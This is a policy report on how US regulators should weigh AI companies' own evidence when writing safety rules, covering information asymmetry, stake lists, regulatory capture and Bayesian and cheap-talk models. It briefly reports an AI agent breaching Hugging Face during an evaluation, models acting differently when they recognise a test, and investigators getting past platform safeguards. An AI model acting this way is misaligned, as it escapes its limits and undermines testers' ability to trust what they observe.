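# How regulators should weigh AI companies' own evidence when designing safety requirements

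## What the regulator must find out, and who knows it

An AI safety requirement is a rule that makes a company test, limit, record or report something about the AI systems it builds. Current US proposals mainly target frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Federal arrangements are so far voluntary. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes an accord that the heads of those three companies and of xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed with President Trump in September 2026. It consists largely of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Congress is now weighing binding rules, and whichever agency has to write them will depend for many of its facts on the companies they would bind.

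The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to write regulations for powerful AI models. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before releasing it, and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to review the model, with a possible 30-day extension.

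Suppose a Commerce official must decide whether regulations should require developers to test, before every release, whether a model can break into a simulated company network. The official would want to know what the test costs, what it found when developers ran it on earlier models, and which past incidents it would have caught. The developer pays for the test and keeps the results, and it usually knows the most about incidents too. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where people share open-source AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began inside one of OpenAI's internal evaluations, with a model the company had not released. An earlier and better contained test might have revealed the danger, or the episode may show that a rule that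 takes effect just before release comes too late. The official cannot decide between these interpretations without OpenAI's records.

### Four questions behind any requirement

As with the network test, anyone writing a safety requirement has to determine how large the risk is, whether the measure reduces it, what the measure costs, and where to set the threshold for which firms or models it covers. Different parties hold the evidence on these four questions.

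Evidence about the size of a risk comes largely from tests on models, and developers control most of the means of testing. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power is privately owned and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies building them. Public bodies run their own tests, but only on models they are given access to. The UK government's AI Security Institute had previously tested Anthropic's models before release, but ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that it did not get this access to Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Later that month, according to Politico's sources, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. A regulator can therefore lose access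 to evidence about a risk for reasons that have little to do with what the developer wants to hide. Victims of an incident also hold some evidence, and Hugging Face presumably has its own traces of the intrusion, but victims see only the harms that reached them.

It is harder to find out whether a measure works, because developers often do not know themselves. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of the science by more than 100 independent experts, found limited evidence on how effective safeguards are across the many real uses of AI systems. A clean test result is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently. Tests do sometimes change decisions. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models after testing could not rule out that the models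 would help novices make biological weapons. Developers can count how often a test result has changed a release and how often users get past a safeguard, but outsiders mostly cannot.

An outsider can show that a safeguard is fallible. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) describes covert tests by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress. GAO's investigators got past the protections of four widely used AI platforms, each within 12 hours. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests included too few trials for statistical significance and did not support comparisons among the platforms. The tests also did not measure how often the protections fail in ordinary use, and the best data on that are in the firms' monitoring records.

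Without the companies' help, outsiders can learn more about the cost of compliance than about the regulator's other questions, because some of the inputs are public. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated what the European Parliament's draft of the EU's AI law would cost the maker of a general-purpose model. It assumed San Francisco salaries, five full-time staff for three months, and a second external evaluation after the first failed. The estimate was between 0.07% and 1.34% of the capital cost of building the model. Those salaries would be much the same for a ten-million-dollar model as for a billion-dollar one, so the share should shrink as training budgets grow.

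But testing itself has become more expensive since 2023. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that larger tests use ever more computing power. One evaluation company was asked to build a harder cybersecurity test, which would require buying unpublished software vulnerabilities that can cost $50,000 or $100,000 each.

The cost of delay is harder to estimate from outside. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the newsletter writer miclchen, quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days are appropriate for most evaluation methods. Miclchen also notes that METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, received access to OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before its release. Some testers told Axios that they now get days. The cost to a developer of three more weeks would depend on its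 sales forecasts and its reading of rivals' plans, which a regulator can't see unless the developer shares them.

Setting a threshold takes as much private information as any other part of a safety requirement. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown of the most powerful systems, has two tests of coverage, according to Broadband Breakfast. The computing used to train the system must be worth more than $100 million at US cloud providers' rates, and a company that sells access to the system must have earned at least $500 million from doing so in the previous year. To justify choosing $100 million over $50 million, the drafters would need to know how many models fall between the two figures and how dangerous those models are. Independent researchers publish estimates of training costs, but the developer has the invoices. Developers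 can now improve a model by using more computing power when it answers instead of when it trains, and Bengio and colleagues warn that this may weaken thresholds based on training. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advise governments to make sure they can change the metric as well as the number.

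*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a regulator needs facts such as training compute, capabilities and deployment status to establish whether a rule covers a developer, but has no power to demand those facts until coverage is established. Choosing a different threshold does not remove this circularity. The paper treats a duty on developers to identify themselves as one way out.

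### What developers know and do not disclose

Information asymmetry exists when a firm knows facts relevant to a rule and the regulator does not. Bengio and colleagues list it separately from gaps in scientific understanding among the obstacles to AI policy, because it would remain even if the science were complete. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model performed on internal evaluations. Much of this information is undisclosed, and some is proprietary. Policymakers also have limited access to information about how developers test for and monitor emerging risks. When a developer decides before a release that the remaining risk is acceptable, no one else has an established way to validate the decision.

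Removing certain material from a model's training data can keep it from learning about biological threats. A regulator considering whether to require such filtering would want to know who already does it, how much it costs, and what useful knowledge the model loses, but developers disclose little about their training data. They have legitimate reasons, because secrecy protects their intellectual property, their lead over competitors and the security of the model. Secrecy can also hide bad practice, such as training on copyrighted or unlicensed work. Bengio and colleagues mention both possibilities but don't suggest that an outsider could tell which one applies.

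In many industries, a regulator that doubts a company's claims can buy the product and test it in a laboratory, but this works only partly for frontier AI. Building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so nobody outside the industry can repeat the work to check a developer's account of it. The companies also have internal systems more capable than anything on sale, and regulators cannot independently find out which ones exist or how the companies use them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* treats this gap as different in kind from the ordinary one, where a company knows more than the regulator about a product on the market.

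AI companies score low on measures of disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports that the average developer's score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so some of the fall may reflect a harder test and a different set of companies. What the companies withhold is more useful to a regulator than the average score. They were most opaque about training data, training compute, and the use and impact of their models after release. The first two are inputs to a threshold, and the last makes up much of the evidence on risk.

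The record is even thinner for Chinese developers. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models from nine companies and found published safety results tied to a specific model for 31 of them. For nine of those 31, the results were published by the time of launch. The companies may have run other tests privately. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers.

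That caveat about private tests applies widely. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies report AI risks, concludes that outsiders cannot distinguish a company that manages its risks well but keeps quiet from one that does not manage them at all. Companies that disclose gain little credit and may invite criticism, so even careful firms have a reason to stay silent. Silence is probably still a mildly bad sign. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that developers may be reluctant to reveal practices that would expose inadequate internal processes, and a firm with sound processes does not have that reason. But a regulator would be rash to rely heavily on silence as evidence, especially when the firm might have told the regulator in confidence what it would not tell the public.

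Regulators should also not assume that a developer is withholding every answer it fails to give. Developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, and nobody can yet give a robust, quantified assurance that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. If the Commerce official asks for the probability that a model will break into a hospital network next year and the developer replies that it does not know, the reply may well be honest. If it is, compelling the developer to answer will only produce a document without that probability.

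### Designing a rule, checking compliance and judging a case

Regulators use firms' evidence for three jobs, and ways of handling evidence that suit one job cause harm in another. Rule design sets what every covered firm must do in future. Compliance checking establishes whether a firm has done what an existing rule requires. Adjudication decides a single case, such as whether a model may go on sale. The American AI Security Act would involve all three. The Commerce Department would write the regulations, and an official would have to verify that developers had handed over the required material. The NSA would examine each model and issue recommendations, and the model's deployment would generally depend on them.

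Much of the recent writing on verifying AI companies' claims focuses on compliance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines its subject as rigorous third-party evaluation of developers' systems and practices against relevant standards, together with third-party verification of their safety and security claims, both with secure access to non-public information. Verifying claims also helps a regulator writing rules, but evaluating developers against a standard helps less, because it takes the standard as given. If an auditor certifies that a developer ran the network test correctly on its last four models, the regulator learns that the firm is diligent, but still does not know whether the test predicts real attacks or belongs in the regulations.

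Regulators should have strong evidence about a firm's conduct before punishing it, but requiring the same proof before writing a rule would be a mistake. A rule concerns models that do not yet exist, so the evidence for it consists of forecasts and averages that nobody could prove in a courtroom. Waiting for proof is also a decision. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench ineffective measures, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Rule-makers still have reason to be careful, because a mistaken rule binds every covered firm until someone amends it, whereas a mistaken ruling mainly affects the parties to one case. From here on, this report deals with rule design and treats audits and case files only as sources of evidence.

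### Why the regulator can neither accept nor ignore what firms say

In the network test example, a developer might tell the official that the test costs $5 million per model and found nothing alarming in ten past models. An official who accepts this will probably drop the requirement. But the developer has a stake in the decision and chose which ten models to mention, so its submission could be entirely true and still give a false impression.

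This kind of selection need not involve bad faith. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish because they were concerned about trade secrets. It also reports that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can be relevant to judging a model's risk. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions and that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish. OpenAI said that it does not seek approval over the full text but does redact confidential information, so even by the companies' own account, some material is screened before the public sees it.

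If the official rejects the submission because it came from a developer, and the $5 million figure is accurate, the regulations may impose a large expense for little safety, or use up testing time that a better test needed. That would also be an error, though it is less likely to make headlines than the first one. A policy of ignoring developers would also discard what they reveal against their own interests, including OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach. The remaining sources have interests too. Rivals gain from rules that burden a competitor, and evaluators need access that developers grant voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that as a result "you have to stay on their good side."

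Bommasani and colleagues summarize their answer as "trust but verify." They conclude from the history of consumer products and the energy industry that governments do better when they draw on industry expertise and also set up ways to check safety claims independently. This principle seems right, but it leaves open how much to believe a claim before anyone has verified it, and what to do when nobody can verify it in time. How far a company's claim should change the regulator's view depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the company would make the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that it would make it if it were false.

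The regulator first lists each item of evidence with its supplier's stake in the outcome. It then decides how far to discount each item and tests it with methods that competition authorities apply to mergers and utility regulators apply to cost claims. Next, it compares the firms' claims with sources independent of them and obtains what is missing, in part through the disclosure laws that some US states and the EU now have. Finally, it makes its decision using the evidence it has by then.

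## Listing the evidence and the stake behind each item

The developer might tell the official that smaller companies could not afford the network test, in addition to making claims about the test's cost and the results on past models. The official should list these three claims separately because the developer knows the cost from its own accounts, chose which results to report, and may be guessing about smaller companies.

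The official gives each claim its own row and records who makes it and in what form, which may be testimony, measured data, an internal record, a commissioned study or a trade association's submission. The official then records the source's stake, meaning what the source gains or loses by the regulator's decision, and how that stake would bias the claim. The hypothetical entries below show how a list for the network test might begin.

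| Claim | Source | Form | Stake | Direction of the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test costs $5 million per model | Developer A, which tests only some models | Testimony | Saves money if the official drops the test | Cost too high |
| The test found nothing alarming in ten models | Developer A | Selected test results | As above | Risk too low |
| The test costs $1 million per model | Developer B, which tests every model | Internal record | Gains if competitors must do the same | Cost too low |
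| Small developers would have to close | Trade association | Submission | Members avoid an expense | Cost too high |
| The test predicts real attacks | University team that designed it | Published study | Gains funding and standing if the rule adopts its test | Benefit too high |
| Intrusions by AI agents are rising | Insurer that sells cyber cover | Claims data | Sells more cover if companies fear intrusions | Risk too high |

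Developers A and B have opposite stakes in the same number, so an official who wrote only "industry" in the source column would leave out the most useful fact in the table.

A company's stake also depends on how a rule is worded. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. Two of the experts brought up Cédric O, a former French official known as a critic of the technology industry. After co-founding the French AI company Mistral, O lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would exempt the company. A company that expects an exemption loses little by supporting strict rules for everyone else. If the Commerce official changes a threshold or adds an exemption, some entries in the stake column will need to change too.

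### Companies that gain from a rule

Many companies argue against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Google's complaint that policymakers have paid disproportionate attention to AI's risks and often ignored the costs of misguided regulation. The paper treats this complaint as part of a wider belief that safety oversight slows development too much. The official would list Google's statement as a claim about costs that includes no measurement, made by a company that saves money if rules stay light.

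An established company can also profit from a rule. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) discusses a US workplace standard for cotton dust. The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that large firms stopped pressing for changes to the standard once they complied with it. He presumed that the cost of the equipment now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the difficulty of changing any US policy, or broad public support could also explain why the firms stopped pressing. The official should therefore record that an incumbent gains from a rule without concluding that this is why it supports the rule.

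The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about why AI companies sometimes ask for regulation. A former congressional staffer thought large companies may want the law to require what they already do, which would spare them new spending and force competitors to meet the same standard. This is Developer B's position in the table. A grantmaker suggested that a company may back rules to gain a political advantage when its competitors are doing something unpopular. A policy analyst thought some companies might simply agree that public safety should come first.

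Two others doubted that developers wanted to use regulation to keep out competitors. One reasoned that developers had not yet commercialized their products successfully, which is no longer true of the leading ones. The other said that barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. That argument is still persuasive, and it fits The Future Society's estimate that compliance would be a small fraction of the cost of building a model. It is weaker for small companies that adapt existing models, if the rule covers them.

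A company can oppose one rule and sponsor another on the same subject, as OpenAI did on child safety in California. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a bill on children's use of chatbots, which the governor vetoed in October 2025. OpenAI then joined the bill's co-sponsor, the advocacy group Common Sense Media, in backing a ballot measure on child safety. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined a coalition that asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure. EPIC argued that the protections were too narrow and that the measure would limit families' ability to sue, at a time when at least seven families were suing OpenAI. If EPIC is right about the text, OpenAI stood to gain if the measure passed, and listing its stake as "supports regulation" would be misleading.

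A company may also gain by overstating danger. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks said the resulting state rules were damaging startups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In August 2026, after Sacks had left the White House post, Fortune (2026) reported that the charge had been repeated.

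If the accusation were evidence in a rulemaking, regulators would need to list the accuser's stake too. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists invest in startups. Reid Hoffman, who defended Anthropic, is a partner at Greylock, a venture firm that has invested in the company (Fortune, 2025). Harrison (2025), in *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?*, traces the large companies' views on AI safety to their financial incentives, but does not examine the incentives of venture investors such as Harrison's own firm, Contrary. The article's disclosures say that Contrary's clients may take positions in the company it discusses. These stakes don't settle whether Anthropic exaggerates, because a company can profit from a true warning.

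Some stakes favour safety. In the economic model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that build on an AI model bear costs when it is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one, and the developer recovers part of its safety spending. The paper assumes that these businesses are all alike. Being able to charge more for safety gives a developer a reason to make its product safer, but also a reason to make it look safer than it is. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, wrote that developers want to avoid an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident because of the backlash it would bring. A careful developer that fears such an accident at a careless rival might sincerely want a rule that binds both.

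### Employees, academics, campaigners and insurers

An employee who owns shares in a developer loses money if a rule lowers the company's value, and may keep the shares after leaving. That person therefore has a financial interest in giving reassurance about the company's models rather than warning about them. The official should ask both current and former employees whether they own shares. The official should also ask where former employees work now, since a job at a rival or a campaign group brings a different stake.

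An academic's row should show grants, paid posts and donated computing as well as the university's name. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, describes arrangements that let researchers draw a technology company's salary and publish under a university's name. Other researchers depend on companies for the computing power needed to study large models. Funding does not prove that a company bought an opinion. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies often support people who already agree with them. These researchers may be sincere, but the official will hear more from them than from equally sincere researchers whom nobody funds. Daniel Carpenter warns in an essay for ProMarket that universities also have interests of their own, because they rely on government and corporate money.

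Campaign groups can have a stake in a rule even without a commercial interest in it. Carpenter and Moss note that labour unions and activists may value safety or the environment more than the wider public does. Campaign groups also have to raise money. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, observes that public interest groups struggle to take part in rulemakings when the issues are hard to present to donors and the media as vivid risks. Their submissions may therefore focus more on dangers that are easy to picture and say little about a dull but important clause on record-keeping.

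An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk it covers, so it has reason to measure well. It may still describe the risk to a regulator in alarming terms, especially if the regulator is considering compulsory insurance. An insurer's stake also depends on who owns it. An expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* proposed that developers form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its policyholders, and police one another through it. The mutual would have good data on incidents, but its owners would be the companies being regulated.

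### What commenters submit to US agencies

When a US agency proposes a rule, it generally has to invite written comments and consider them before it decides. Many of the rows in an official's list will come from this process. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined who supplies evidence in such comments on AI. They collected 13,698 comments from 40 federal dockets, the public files for a proposed rule or a request for information. Removing comments shorter than two pages, near-identical campaign letters and some other material left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the citations and then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length and for differences among organizations and dockets.

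A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. At equal length, universities cited 2.40 times as many sources as businesses, civil society organizations 2.32 times, government bodies 2.15 times, and trade associations 1.67 times, while individuals cited fewer than businesses. Universities' lead was largest in research articles, which they cited about eight times as often as businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which companies rely on informal sources and their associations make the legal case.

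The researchers had expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters do, because an earlier study had found this among food companies. But no difference between types of commenter was statistically reliable. Of 779 commenters, 55.8% cited their own organization's work at least once, and 38 of them accounted for more than half of all such citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society organizations, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Regulators should therefore check every submission for self-citation, not only those from companies.

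Preprints, which are papers released before peer review, made up 41.9% of the citations to research, and their share did not differ reliably among types of commenter. When businesses cited their own research, 64.1% of those citations were to preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities. Tran and colleagues offer this comparison as a lead for further study, since it includes only 117 self-citations by businesses. They also write that businesses are the most likely to cite their own research, but their figures show universities doing so far more, in 40.3% of the works they cited compared with 15.6% for businesses. In the evidence list, a developer's citation of its own preprint belongs in the developer's row, because the paper has the same source and stake as the comment.

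Citation counts measure how much support a commenter offers, not the quality of that support. Tran and colleagues did not examine how commenters used each source, and they often could not tell what a cited website contained. Because the count identifies self-citation by author affiliation, it would miss a study that a company paid an outside consultant to write. The count also omits evidence that needs no citation. If Developer B sent the official its invoices for the network test, they might be the best cost data in the docket, but they would not raise its citation count. Tran and colleagues also left out supplementary attachments, which sometimes included research papers.

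### Information capture, and the difficulty of proving capture

Information capture is the influence a party gains over a regulator through the volume, complexity or selection of the information it supplies. Wagner, writing mainly about US pollution rules, explains how volume and complexity create this influence. The law requires an agency to consider everything it receives but hardly limits what anyone may send, and Wagner calls this lack of limits "filter failure". Well-funded participants send letters, memos, comments and petitions throughout the process. Groups with less money cannot keep up, so they drop out, and the agency hears mostly from the well-funded participants. This can happen without anyone intending it, and even when officials are determined to resist.

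An evidence list helps readers find the claims that matter to the decision. A 400-page submission may contain a dozen of them, which a small campaign group can answer more easily than the whole document. The list can organize the record, but the agency still has to consider all of it.

Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone give AI companies this kind of control, since businesses supplied less evidence than most other organizations. But companies have other channels. In the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues, only one expert mentioned information overload. Experts in 15 interviews mentioned agenda-setting, such as steering officials towards some risks and away from others, and 13 mentioned advocacy, which includes private meetings. Nine described companies withholding information or sharing it selectively. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies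 that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A list of only written comments would miss most of this, so the official should also enter claims from meetings and calls, with the date and who was present.

These interviews are limited evidence because Wei and colleagues contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Even so, most interviewees did not believe that US policy on such AI was already captured. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that protect incumbents.

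Birhane and colleagues are more alarmed and say policymakers should treat capture of AI regulation as an emergency. They defined 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, sponsorship of research and exaggeration of what AI can do, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. Two people read each article separately. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35, and they settled the differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues say the study does not measure how much capture occurs. The count can't show this because 25 of the articles came from a collection made to cover the subject, and lobbying counts as a mechanism whether or not it succeeds. The 27 mechanisms are more useful as a checklist for the stake column. One of them is public officials holding a stake in a company, which is a reason to list the interests of the agency's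 own advisers.

Carpenter and Moss set a higher standard for claiming that capture has occurred. The person making the claim must say what the public interest requires, in terms that someone could show to be wrong. They must also show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended this change and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Showing that a rule suits a company does not by itself meet any of these conditions. The rule may suit it by coincidence or mistake, or because the public's interest and the company's overlap.

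An 1892 letter illustrates the gap between what a company wants from its regulator and what the regulator does. In it, the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek to abolish the new federal railway regulator, predicting that it would come to "take the business and railroad view of things." Scholars have often quoted the letter as proof of regulatory capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it records only what one interested observer expected. In an evidence list, the letter would be an internal record and good evidence of what Olney wanted, but a separate row would have to show what the regulator did.

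Carpenter and Moss accept that this demanding standard may miss some real cases. A regulator drafting a rule seldom needs to meet it. The regulator has to know that Developer B would gain from a testing requirement, because that affects how to read B's cost figure, but does not have to prove that B is capturing the agency. Even if B had some undue influence, that alone would not justify abandoning the rule. Carpenter and Moss suspect that special interests make most regulation, perhaps all of it, serve the public less well than it could, but that they far less often make regulation do more harm than good.

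### Signs of a bad list

The most serious fault is one source appearing under several names. While OpenAI was backing its California ballot measure, a group called the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition sought endorsements from child-safety organizations. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* reports that some people involved did not know OpenAI was funding it. According to Futurism's *Open Secrets*, lawyers working for OpenAI founded the coalition. An official who received a letter from OpenAI, another from the coalition and ten endorsements might count twelve sources, even though one company had organized them all. The endorsing groups may well have agreed with the proposals, but their signatures would add no new facts about child safety.

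A search of public records would have revealed the link. OpenAI (2026) listed the coalition in a California state filing that January, under a name that included the words "sponsored by OpenAI". Press reports also need to be traced to their sources. Gizmodo relied on the San Francisco Standard, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding* took the $10 million figure from The Wall Street Journal. Listing all four as separate confirmations would count the original reporting more than once.

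It is also a bad sign if the official fills in the stake column for companies but not for academics and campaigners, gives every developer the same stake, or bases a conclusion on the number of rows on each side. The mix of people who respond to a consultation depends partly on how the government asks. *Lost in Translation* (2025) found that this mix varied significantly across three countries' AI consultations, reflecting differences in outreach and design as well as in public concerns.

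Gaps are harder to notice, because sources submit what they have and what helps them. The official can look for gaps by sorting the rows under the four questions about risk, effectiveness, cost and threshold. If twenty rows cover what the network test costs and none cover whether it predicts real attacks, the official should add a row for the missing claim, leave the source blank, and note who might know the answer.

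## How far to discount a statement made by an interested party

Suppose Developer A writes to the official that the network test is too costly. The evidence list shows that A saves money if the official drops the test, but it does not show how far to believe the letter. Bayes' theorem gives a way to work this out, and the arithmetic is simplest with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The theorem then reads:

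odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

### A complaint and an admission from the same firm

Before opening the letter, the official thinks there is a 0.30 probability that the requirement is too costly, meaning that it would cost more than the added safety is worth. The odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. If the requirement is too costly, A will say so with probability 0.95. But A would like to avoid the cost even if the safety is worth it, and the official thinks A would then make the same claim with probability 0.80. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.95/0.80, or 1.19. Multiplying the odds by 1.19 gives 0.51, or a probability of about 0.34, so the letter raises the official's belief by only four percentage points.

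Suppose instead that A writes that it can bear the cost. If A always either complains or admits this, it makes the admission with probability 0.05 when the requirement is too costly and 0.20 when it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.25, so the official's belief that the requirement is too costly falls from 0.30 to about 0.10. The admission changes this belief more than five times as much as the complaint does, although the same firm made both statements and had the same stake each time.

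The admission is a statement against interest because it harms the position of the party making it. It can be strong evidence even when the party is not very honest. In this example, A would deny that the cost is bearable four times out of five when it is. The official can still rely on the admission because A would hardly ever make it if it were false.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) calls a signal "neutral" if it is equally likely whatever the truth is. Such a signal does not change any belief. If A had a 0.95 probability of complaining about any proposed rule, whether or not the rule was bearable, its letter would be neutral and the official's estimate would stay at 0.30.

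How far to discount a firm's statement depends on what the firm would have said if the facts had been different. The size of its stake is only a guide to that. The hypothetical figures below all start from a 0.30 probability that the requirement is too costly.

| Source and statement | Probability of the statement if too costly | Probability if bearable | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
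| Developer A: "too costly" | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 0.34 |
| Developer A: "bearable" | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| A developer with A's stake that seldom complains without cause: "too costly" | 0.95 | 0.20 | 4.75 | 0.67 |
| Developer B, which gains if rivals must test: "bearable" | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| An engineer with no stake: "too costly" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.89 |
| The same engineer: "bearable" | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

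A flat discount, such as counting everything a developer says at half the weight of the engineer's word, misjudges both complaints and admissions. A's complaint would raise the official's belief to about 0.60, which is far too high, and A's admission would lower it only to 0.16, which is not low enough. The flat discount is also inconsistent. The official expects a complaint with probability 0.845 (0.30 × 0.95 plus 0.70 × 0.80), so before opening the letter, the official should expect to hold a belief of about 0.53 after reading it. That is inconsistent with a current belief of 0.30. With the correct figures, the two possible beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly 0.30.

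Some statements only appear to go against the speaker's interest. Developer B calls the cost bearable in the same words A might use, but B wants its competitors to pay for testing, so its statement lowers the belief only to 0.24. An admission may also contain self-serving parts. A company would hardly invent a breach like the one OpenAI disclosed at Hugging Face, so the official can believe it happened. If the same announcement praised the company's quick response, that part would need the ordinary discount. A company also loses little by admitting something that a victim is about to reveal.

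### Rough claims and exact claims

A's complaint carries information only because A is a little less likely to complain when the cost is bearable. That difference disappears if A loses nothing by complaining, nobody can check the complaint, and A always wants the test dropped. *Lecture 4*, from a course at MIT (Wolitzky, 2024), gives this as a case where every equilibrium is uninformative. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing only its own.

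The interests of a developer and a regulator often conflict only partly. A developer seeking a longer timetable, for example, may want the official to overestimate the cost of a test somewhat without concluding that the test is impossible. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analyses how much a better-informed party can communicate in such cases through "cheap talk", meaning messages that are free to send and that the listener cannot verify. It shows that the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

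In the simplest version of their model, a sender knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver chooses a number as its action and wants it to match the true number. The sender wants the action to equal the true number plus a fixed bias, b. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the receiver's action and the action that side wants.

Suppose the number is the cost of the network test, on a scale from zero to $10 million, and A wants the official's estimate to be $1 million too high, which is a bias of 0.1. If the official believed exact figures, A would add $1 million to the true cost. An official who expected this would subtract $1 million, so A would add $2 million, and the two would never settle on what a figure means.

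A rougher statement can survive. Suppose A says only "low" or "high", with a cut-off at t. The official's best estimate after "low" is the middle of the lower range, t/2, and after "high" it is the middle of the upper range, (1 + t)/2. A developer whose cost is exactly t must be indifferent between the two messages, so the estimate it wants, t + b, must lie halfway between them:

t + b = (1 + 2t)/4, which gives t = 1/2 − 2b

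With a bias of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3, or $3 million. The official estimates $1.5 million after hearing "low" and $6.5 million after hearing "high". A developer whose true cost is $2 million wants the official to believe it is $3 million. It says "low", because $1.5 million is closer to $3 million than $6.5 million is. A developer whose true cost is $3.5 million wants an estimate of $4.5 million. It says "high", because $6.5 million is closer to that than $1.5 million is.

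As the bias grows, the cut-off falls, reaching zero at a bias of 1/4. Every developer then says "high", so the message conveys no information. A smaller bias allows more ranges. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula, in which each range is longer than the one below it by four times the bias. A third range fits only when the bias is under 1/12, so a bias of 0.1 allows at most two ranges, while a bias of 0.01 allows up to seven.

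So if A names a figure of $5 million, the official may learn only that the true figure is above $3 million. Even that reduces the official's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) from about $2.9 million with no message to $1.8 million with two possible messages. Wolitzky shows that with these preferences both A and the official do better when more information gets through, whatever the bias. Economists have applied the model widely. *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey of theory and experiments by Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), mentions work that uses it to explain why credit ratings are so coarse.

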